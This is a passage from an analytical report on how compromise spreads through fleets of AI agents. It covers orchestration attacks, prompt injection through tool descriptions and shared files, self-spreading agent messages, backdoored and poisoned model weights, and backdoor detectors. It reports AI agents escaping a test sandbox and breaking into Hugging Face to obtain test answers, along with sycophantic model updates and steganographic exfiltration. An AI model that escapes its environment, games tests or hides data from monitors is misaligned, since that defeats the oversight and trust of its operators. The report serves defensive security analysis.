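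The Go1 service was a shared channel that could expose every connected robot at once, regardless of location. An infection that uses the Bluetooth flaw spreads like the outbreaks in Nagaraj and Lee's model, so the danger depends on how many other robots are in range. It could spread among fifty robots in one warehouse but not from a robot alone in a house.

The largest robot fleet that anyone is publicly known to have accessed belonged to customers of DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. When he connected with his own vacuum's access token, the servers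 treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

The fault was in the cloud service, which checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but not which vacuums were his. DJI says it encrypted all traffic between the vacuums and its servers. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data in transit, but it doesn't protect data that the server sends to the wrong customer.

The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes as a reporter watched. Using only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum in another country, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. He also watched live video from his own vacuum without entering its security code. He said he had earlier been able to drive other vacuums and see and hear through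 them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked that kind of access before the demonstration, so The Verge could not confirm his claim.

DJI acknowledged that strangers could in theory have watched live video. It fixed the fault on its servers on 8 and 10 February, so owners had nothing to install. The first fix missed some servers. About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that it had solved the problem, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him. Central control let DJI fix the fault quickly, but it also left every vacuum exposed until DJI had fixed the last server.

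In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. However, it told The Verge that researchers were responsible for nearly all the suspicious activity, with "a handful of potential exceptions". When DJI launched its next robot vacuums in September 2026, Campbell (2026) covered the launch under the headline *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*.

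Hackers have also carried out real attacks on household robots. In 2024, according to The Verge, they took over robot vacuums made by another Chinese company, Ecovacs, and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse. A robot vacuum can frighten people and spy on them, but it is too light and slow to do much physical harm. The same access to a fleet of cars or humanoid robots would be far more dangerous.

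### How far central control reached and what limited the harm

| Case | Type | What the intruder could command | Effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Attack | Breakers at more than 50 substations | About 225,000 customers lost power for hours | Engineers operated substations by hand |
| Jeep, 2015 | Demonstration | Up to 471,000 vehicles, by the researchers' estimate | One test car | Speed checks in the car, then a block by the mobile network |
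| Kaseya, 2021 | Attack | Computers managed by fewer than 60 service firms | Up to 1,500 businesses received ransomware | Service firms switched off their VSA servers |
| Viasat, 2022 | Attack | Modems in one section of the network | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Separate network sections, and turbines with their own controllers |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Attack | Substation equipment at 30 or more sites | Loss of remote monitoring and control | Generation did not need the damaged equipment |
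| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Attack | The plant's controllers | Short stop of a turbine | Staff on site with backups |
| DJI, 2026 | Demonstration | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | Data on other people's homes exposed | DJI's correction on its servers |

In the most encouraging cases, the turbines behind Viasat's modems and at the Polish wind farms kept working after losing contact with their central systems. But neither attacker sent the turbines a harmful command, so these cases don't show whether the turbines would have rejected one. In Ukraine and at the smaller heating plant, the attackers did send commands, and the equipment carried them out. A local controller that runs well by itself is good protection when contact is lost. To protect against an attacker who controls the central system, it would also have to reject some commands, as the Jeep did when it ignored steering commands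 at speed.

Manual operation restored power in Ukraine because engineers could reach some 50 substations within hours. The attackers there also worked largely by hand, opening breakers one after another from the dispatchers' screens. The attacker at Viasat used commands that disabled hundreds of modems each minute. Repairing devices one at a time is too slow after an attack on tens of thousands of them, and operators can rely on it less as a single command reaches more devices.

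Fleets of AI agents have few of these local protections. An agent that uses a vendor's hosted model can't keep working if the connection fails. It also lacks the physical limits of machinery. The nearest equivalent is a limit that another system enforces, such as a bank that refuses all payments above a fixed amount. That limit only helps if it can't be changed from the console that controls the agents, because otherwise an intruder who took over the console could raise it.

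Staff could still take over the agents' work by hand if they remember how to do it and have their own access to the systems. ICS-CERT's warning about automation applies here. A company that has used agents to process invoices for a year may still have people who can do the job, but it is less likely to have enough of them to replace 2,000 agents on the same afternoon.

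## Attacks through the layer that coordinates agents

The orchestration layer is the closest thing an agent fleet has to a power company's control room. It has several components, often from different suppliers, and an intruder who gets into one doesn't automatically control the rest. The harm depends on which component the intruder controls and which actions the surrounding systems block.

### One task from start to finish

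Suppose one of the five companies in the earlier example wants to replace an outdated payment library in 40 of its programs. An engineer adds the job to the queue where the company's 2,000 coding agents get their work. An intruder who controlled the queue could add fake jobs and reword or delete real ones, and the agents would treat whatever they found there as normal work. They would still have only their existing permissions, so a fake job to copy the customer database would fail if none of them could open it.

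A planner, usually an agent itself, might divide a job into 40 subtasks and start a worker agent for each. Reid and colleagues recommend that a worker generally get only part of the planner's authority. Where software enforces this, an intruder in the planner could misdirect all 40 workers but couldn't give them access that the planner lacks. If each worker inherits all of the planner's authority, hijacking one worker can do as much damage as hijacking the whole job. Giving each team of workers its own planner would keep an intruder in one planner from influencing the other teams.

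Next, the workers receive messages and a list of tools. Many products describe tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model reads this description as trusted context. Anyone who can edit the company's tool list can therefore influence every agent that loads it. Even honest-looking wording can affect which tools agents use, because they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. But a new description doesn't change a tool's code or the account it uses, so an intruder who can edit only the list can't make a read-only tool delete files.

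When a worker needs the code repository, its request may pass through a gateway that adds the necessary key. The agent never holds the key, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing it. But the gateway stores many keys, and an intruder there could use all of them and read or alter every request and reply. Companies also use gateways such as LiteLLM, whose poisoned releases were discussed earlier, to reach models from several vendors. Someone who controls a model gateway can change the answers that agents receive without touching any model. The intruder still couldn't use keys stored elsewhere or override rules that the receiving service enforces. For example, if the repository requires a second person to approve each change, the intruder couldn't get around that rule unless the gateway also held that person's key.

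Finally, the workers save their results in a shared memory for later jobs. A false entry there could mislead any agent that reads it, including one that starts months later. Planting a false entry is slower and less certain than changing a task, because an agent has to find the entry and act on it. But the entry can outlast the intrusion, because replacing keys and restoring the planner do not remove it.

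Because stolen keys work without the agents, the gateway is probably the most attractive target for a thief.

### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep records about their clients. Each connection used an OAuth token, a digital pass that lets one service act inside another without a password. Drift's cloud systems could therefore access data from many unrelated companies, much like the gateway in the example.

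The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. Salesloft did not say how the attackers got into the GitHub account, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), writing for Google's threat intelligence team, describe what happened next in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, which ended the attackers' access through Drift for all customers at once. Any passwords or keys the attackers had already found would have kept working until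 each customer replaced them.

At first, Salesloft said the theft didn't affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Operators would do well to assume from the start that any break-in at a token store may have compromised every token in it, because investigators may need weeks to learn which ones the intruders used.

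The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but only 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The smaller figure leaves out companies that had not finished checking or chose not to announce anything. Larsen and colleagues give no total.

None of these accounts mentions any change to what Drift's chat agents said or did. The attackers used the agents' access directly, without going through the agents, so safeguards in the model could not have stopped them. Narrow tokens did limit some of the damage, because at a company that used Google Workspace, the email tokens opened only the accounts specifically connected to Drift. Investigators also found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's own application, which ran in a separate environment.

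### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Thousands of agents read what others write there, so it resembles a message channel and shared memory that no employer controls, although it doesn't assign tasks.

On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services. A missing access rule caused the exposure. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all the site's code. Moltbook closed the gaps with four rounds of fixes over about three hours. After the first fix, Wiz could no longer read the most sensitive tables but could still edit posts, which Moltbook took another 75 minutes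 to stop.

The 1.5 million tokens belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, because nothing limited how many agents a person could register. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agents interacting on Moltbook at its peak in the tens of thousands. The figure of 1.5 million exposed agents is therefore at least 15 times the active population.

A stolen token let its holder post and send messages under an agent's name, but it did not give control of the agent's computer, its model or its other accounts. To gain that control, an intruder would have had to plant instructions in posts and hope that agents obeyed them. Wiz edited a post, which showed that planting instructions was possible, but it didn't test whether agents would obey them. It reports no misuse by anyone else.

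Others tried to plant instructions without using the database. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in Moltbook posts within 72 hours, including 60 copies of one post from a single source. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found attempts to start self-spreading messages on the site, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Posting is easy, so the 506 attempts are better evidence of people's interest in such attacks than of the chance that one works.

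### Scenarios from agencies and researchers

In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe three weaknesses in orchestration that could let one compromise affect many agents. These warnings go beyond the recorded cases, and the agencies present the weaknesses as risks and hypothetical examples rather than as incidents.

- **Shared secrets.** If several agents use the same key, a thief can steal it from the least protected one and act as any of them. Replacing the key then interrupts them all.
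- **Implicit trust.** If one agent accepts whatever another sends, a compromise of the second can also affect the first.
- **Cached permissions.** If software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, the agent can go on using access that the operator has since withdrawn.

In the agencies' example of implicit trust, a small fault makes agents pass an unclear subtask back and forth until computing resources run short. Agents then accept one another's invented results, and one of them picks a malicious tool. Instructions from that tool compromise a second agent and expose sensitive documents. The complete sequence is much less likely than any single step because so many things have to go wrong in turn, and a check at any step could stop it.

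To illustrate the risk of cached permissions, the agencies imagine a customer-support system in which an intruder takes over an outside scheduling component. The agent relies on old approvals to reach account functions that should need a fresh check, and the intruder moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Reid and colleagues give a simpler example with no attacker. A company mistakenly sets a purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000 and corrects it to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent read its limit only at the start, it agrees to a deal above the new one.

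The same delay would be dangerous during an attack, because reducing a suspect agent's permissions is one of the first things an operator would try. Checking permissions at every request removes the delay, but then a failure of the permission service can stop the whole fleet, so the operator has to make that service unusually reliable.

Reid and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack on a shared tool registry. Agents at many organisations connect to a popular community server for services such as market data and translation. An attacker submits a routine-looking update to one tool, or breaks into the server itself. The tool still returns correct data, but its replies now also contain the attacker's instructions. Some agents follow the instructions, while others summarise the reply and pass them on to agents used by colleagues or partner companies. Within hours, the instructions reach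 agents at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another.

In the defended version, publishers sign their tools and the registry can quickly withdraw a bad one. Agents treat replies as untrusted, remove anything that looks like an instruction, and keep logs that let investigators trace the attack. A signature doesn't expose a bad update that the publisher signed as usual, as SolarWinds did, or a false reply from a server that an attacker controls. Withdrawing the tool works in both cases, but only after somebody notices the problem. Filtering replies can work before then, but it will make mistakes because some replies legitimately contain instructions, such as how to correct a failed request.

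Registries may also find it harder to get answers about the tools they list, because many AI-written tools may have no person who knows the code well. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

The first half of the scenario has already happened on a small scale, when the email tool that posed as a Postmark product copied users' messages. The evidence that agents would pass instructions on to one another comes mainly from experiments.

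### How far messages spread in experiments

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages designed to persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. In their first setting, six agents shared a software project. The researchers gave one agent a belief to promote and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

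Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A call for AI supremacy over humans took hold among agents that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

The second setting tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their conversation after each meeting, so a message could survive only in their files. The researchers tested the same beliefs and added four messages that asked for an action, ranging from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The spread of these action messages depended heavily on where an infected agent stored the text. The agent infected its next contact 55% of the time when the message was in a file that the software loaded into the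 system prompt at every start. With any other file, this happened 17% of the time, mostly because the agent failed to bring the message up.

Based on the branching ratio, an outbreak of the first kind continues if each infected agent meets about two new agents, while an outbreak of the second kind needs about six. Stopping agents from rewriting their own standing instructions would therefore probably slow an outbreak considerably.

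Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted these messages too. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy, but it was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator can't assume a model is safe because it is generally capable or because it resisted a different message.

The most effective defence was adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions. Warned agents were almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. They often persuaded infected agents to delete the message. The warning takes almost no effort to add, but an operator should first check how often warned agents refuse genuine requests from colleagues.

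Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, which ran on models from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. Each agent acted for a person, and many had built up weeks of conversations. The researchers sent one agent a message that asked for private data and told it to forward the request. All six agents in the test group disclosed data and passed the message on. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' owners. No agent recognised the attack, and it stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

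In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. A few agents began posting security warnings unprompted, and others later refused attacks that had worked before. These tests show that attacks can spread this way, but six agents are too few to establish a reliable rate.

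### Whether deployed agents are less trusting

Agents in laboratory groups may believe one another more readily than agents at work do. Several results from Papadopoulos and colleagues support this objection. Agents with no task or defined role were the most susceptible to the messages, while busy agents often got distracted and forgot to pass them on. Spread fell when the researchers told agents that they were on a social network. In a local copy of Moltbook, where unrelated posts surrounded the message, the researchers used the same search methods and found nothing that spread well by persuasion. Reid and colleagues found that few companies deliberately connect their agents, which also suggests that outbreaks have fewer routes in practice.

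The Microsoft platform is evidence against the objection, because its agents had owners, histories and reputations to protect and still forwarded the harmful message. But this was an internal test, and some of the models were already old. Microsoft also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to attacks in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in networks of agents. This comparison doesn't show that networks make a resistant model vulnerable, because both the models and the settings differed.

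*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests a case in which agents don't need to trust one another. In its simulated offices and households, personal assistants had private memories and couldn't message each other, but their users asked them to read and write shared files. In the larger simulations, the attack spread from one altered file to 60–80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight steps. A warning about messages from other agents might not help, because each assistant was reading a file that its own user had given it. This route also exists in ordinary companies, where Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different employees can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

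These rates are probably higher than an attacker could expect in practice. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, and the main version worked only if assistants could send files to an outside service that the attacker controlled. Strict limits on outgoing connections, like those that neutralised the SolarWinds backdoor in some networks, block those transfers. Without that service, the attack lost detail each time an assistant copied it.

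The objection is weak when the intruder controls the orchestration layer. The fleet can't function unless worker agents follow their planner, so an intruder in the planner can send each worker a harmful instruction that looks like an ordinary subtask. The instruction doesn't need to spread beyond that worker, so a warning about self-spreading ideas would give the worker no reason to refuse it. The company then depends on limits that hold even when its agents obey the intruder, such as a repository that blocks each change until a second person approves it.

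## Altered model weights and system prompts

An attacker who can change a model's weights can affect every agent that uses the model, without sending the agents false tasks or stealing their keys. The agents will plan with the attacker's version of the model even if their software, settings and permissions stay as the operator left them. A vendor's system prompt has a similar reach, because one text can come before every conversation, though people can read a prompt and can't read weights.

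If someone removes a password check from a program, a comparison of the old and new code shows the missing lines. Comparing two versions of a model may show only that billions of numbers have changed slightly, as they do in ordinary training. An engineer can't tell from those numbers whether the model has learned better French or acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that can be set to appear only under a certain condition. People therefore judge models by their behaviour, usually with a fixed set of tests. If no test meets the backdoor's condition, the altered model can score as well as the original.

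An operator that uses a hosted model can't compare weight files, because the vendor keeps them. A firm that runs open weights on its own machines can examine the file, but it has to decide whether to trust everyone who handled it.

### Theft, tampering and substitution

A thief who copies a weights file can run the model for free, train away its refusals or study it for weaknesses. The original file doesn't change, so the agents that use it behave as before. The theft may still put those agents at risk later, because the thief can practise tricking a private copy before trying the same text on them. Tampering changes the agents, but it requires the ability to alter the file or the training behind it, which a thief may never get. Limits on how much data can leave a server slow down theft but don't stop someone from overwriting the file.

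An attacker can tamper with a model during training or after its release. They might get harmful documents into the training data, so that the vendor unknowingly releases an altered model. Or they might replace a sound model with a different file before it reaches the operator. A digital signature on the model would expose the replacement but not the poisoned training data, because the vendor would sign the altered model as its own.

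Open models often pass through several parties between the developer and the operator. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that anyone who fine-tunes a model, merges it with another, compresses it or repackages it could also alter its behaviour. A company that downloads a compressed copy of a famous model may be relying mostly on whoever compressed it.

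In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, someone uploaded a model that gave false information to a public hub, where it looked just like the real one. This showed that a lookalike can get onto a public site, but it wasn't an attack on anyone's agents. AISLE, which sells a security platform, goes too far in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* when it cites PoisonGPT as an example of something that "has already happened in the wild".

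### Backdoors in experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers taught models to write sound code most of the time but to add security flaws when the prompt mentioned a certain year. They then put the models through three standard kinds of safety training. As Matsuoka recounts, none reliably removed the hidden behaviour.

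Adversarial training sometimes made a model's backdoor harder for testers to find. In this method, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. In those cases, the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their results don't show how many released models contain one.

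They also controlled the training. An outside attacker normally doesn't, and would have to get documents into the text that a vendor collects. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In the biggest training run, those documents made up only 0.00016% of the text.

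The hidden behaviour in this study was harmless, because the models only produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. Matsuoka cautions that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data, or that they would be enough for the much larger leading models.

Researchers have planted more complicated behaviour in agents, but they ran the training themselves, which gave them far more control than an attacker who can only plant documents on the internet. In BackReveal, a 2026 experiment that Matsuoka describes, they trained three open models to look up a user's stored information and send it to an outside server when certain topics came up. They generated 125,000 examples for each subject area, though fewer might have worked.

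The hidden behaviour appeared in over 94% of the conversations that should have triggered it, while the models' scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. An operator who compared scores from before and after the alteration would probably have seen nothing wrong. The experiment used invented user profiles and relied on agents that could read stored user information and contact an unapproved address. Strict limits on outgoing connections would have blocked the transfer.

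Such limits can't block every leak. In TrojanStego, another experiment in Matsuoka's survey, models hid a secret in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver who knew the encoding recovered it with 87% accuracy. The secret was only 32 bits long, about four letters, so the method is poorly suited to stealing a customer database, but it could leak a short code through a report that a company sends out anyway.

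*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its normal job but, under one condition, also makes a hidden tool call that sends out credentials. Someone who checked only whether the agent did its job would miss the theft. The proposed defence includes run-time guardrails, which examine what an agent does without needing its weights or training data. Operators that use hosted models could therefore run such checks themselves.

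### What detectors can find

In 2026, researchers published several ways to look for a backdoor before it does harm. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three clues. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model also tends to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, which can reveal the trigger. An incomplete version of the trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

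In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy never learns the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and look for those where the internal activity differs most.

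*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each, and tested several ways of searching for the trigger. The table includes their most successful method, which tries thousands of words in turn. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from Matsuoka.

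| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model files | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The model files, and clean models to compare them with | Found every backdoor in the study. Flagged 2 of 6 clean models at first, and none of the 6 after a correction |
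| Haselhorst and colleagues | The model files, a clean model and a wide range of prompts | Ranked suspicious prompts far better than chance for all eight planted backdoors |
| Hughes and colleagues' word search | The model files, and knowledge of the behaviour to look for | Picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. If a company scanned 100,000 public models, 100 of which had a backdoor, a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones. An alarm would then justify examining a model more closely, but not accusing its publisher.

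False alarms can also depend on how a developer trains its models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports two false alarms, both on clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The correction removed this effect, and the detector still found all 50 backdoored models in that test. But the threshold for one of the three model families relies on a single clean model, so the detector needs testing on models from many more developers.

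A more basic limitation of the word search is that Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. The test therefore shows that a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. If the trigger could be any two of those words in order, a defender would have about 576 million combinations to test. Some of the backdoors had no trigger word and responded to mentions of a particular person.

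Three automated search methods that didn't start from a list found text that got around the models' safety training, but they never found the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, many of the poisoned models also became unusually easy to trick in general, which a tester could notice without knowing the trigger.

The ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues requires less prior knowledge but leaves more work for a person, who has to read the most suspicious groups of prompts and work out what they have in common. On a measure of the ten most suspicious groups, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.02 or less, it scored between 0.30 and 0.80. The test may have been easier than a real search because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection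 of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. When they tried to train a backdoor to hide from their method, the hidden behaviour weakened too.

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for the memorised fragments that Microsoft's scanner uses, but found only weak signs of them in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. An attacker targeting a coding agent would more likely want open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which is harder to detect.

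All four methods need the model files, so operators that rent a hosted model must rely on the vendor to apply these methods. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with at most 14 billion weights.

Other researchers look for triggered requests while a model is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports perfect detection on a model trained to evade detectors that monitor its internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria trained models to switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. A defender might therefore be able to block a triggered request without being able to repair the model. The Inria researchers also knew the trigger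 in advance, which defenders usually don't.

### Updates that changed a model for everyone

The best-documented change to a widely used model was an accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the new version "overly flattering or agreeable". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the new version also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

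OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results from users. Trying the update on a few users first didn't expose the problem. Unlike the crashes at CrowdStrike's customers, flattery can improve the ratings a company is watching, so a small trial only helps if the company also measures something that would reveal it.

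By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for up to five days. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It now says it will announce even subtle updates and treat problems with behaviour as a reason to block a release.

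OpenAI's accounts are about people chatting with ChatGPT, not about agents. But the same tendency to be too agreeable could do more damage in a fleet where one agent reviews another's work, because the reviewer would approve bad code.

Two incidents with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, involved the instructions given to the model. In one, on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours. It quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X that told it to give a specific response on a political topic.

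xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised new checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and that it has since published Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

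The May incident was more like an attack than the GPT-4o update was, because somebody used the vendor's own channel without permission. The change required no machine learning skill, and a single edit affected Grok's replies across X.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change xAI made to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In a statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead attributes the posts to an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the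 old code and restructured the system.

Both changes may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much each mattered. If xAI's explanation is right, publishing the system prompt was only a partial remedy, because outsiders couldn't see instructions that other software added afterwards. An operator of agents faces the same problem when its own settings, a vendor's prompt and several skills add text to a request. The operator should record and review the complete text that reaches the model.

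Grok's replies were so offensive that users noticed within hours. A change that made purchasing agents slightly favour one supplier could go unnoticed for much longer, even though the altered prompt would be easy to read.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download models and datasets, so an intruder who could alter its files might reach many operators at once. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

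According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private source repository, but nobody merged the change, and it led to no release or deployment.

Neither company has reported any change to the weights of hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, says that the company verified its container images and published packages as clean and found no evidence of tampering with public models. The finding on models is a weaker assurance than verifying each file. The summary of a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is firmer. It states that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently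 connected to the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

The agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to alter other people's models, so the incident is poor evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped an intruder who tried to alter them. Inside OpenAI's own research systems, agents replaced a trusted software image with one they controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. The image didn't contain model weights, but someone could replace a model in much the same way if operators fetched it by name from a shared store.

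### Whether tampered weights have turned agents against their operators

No public case shows tampered weights turning deployed agents against their operators. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of the full sequence, from a dormant backdoor to coordinated damage. The backdoored weights in that review come from controlled experiments. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, but these contained ordinary malicious code that ran when someone loaded the file. Microsoft treats such code as conventional malware, which existing scanners can look for, and distinguishes it from behaviour a model has learned.

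Attackers have good reasons to choose ordinary credential stealers over model backdoors. A backdoor planted in training data may take months to reach a released model, if it survives, and the attacker can't know which agents will use the model or what they will have permission to do. An intruder who controls a vendor's training system could avoid some of this uncertainty, but would usually have quicker ways to profit from that access.

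The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no tampered models are in use, because backdoors are designed to stay hidden, detectors still miss some of them, and customers of hosted models can't scan the weights. Investigators could also mistake a backdoor for something else. Matsuoka points out that altered weights, a false entry in an agent's memory and a malicious web page can all produce the same record of tool calls. An investigator who finds that an agent sent customer data to a stranger will probably suspect a web page first, since prompt injection is far more common. To rule out the model, they would need the exact weights the agent used, along with its memory and the full text of its prompts. Replacing the model and clearing the memory immediately could destroy that evidence, as resetting the controllers did at the Polish heating plant.

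## Verifying and staging updates

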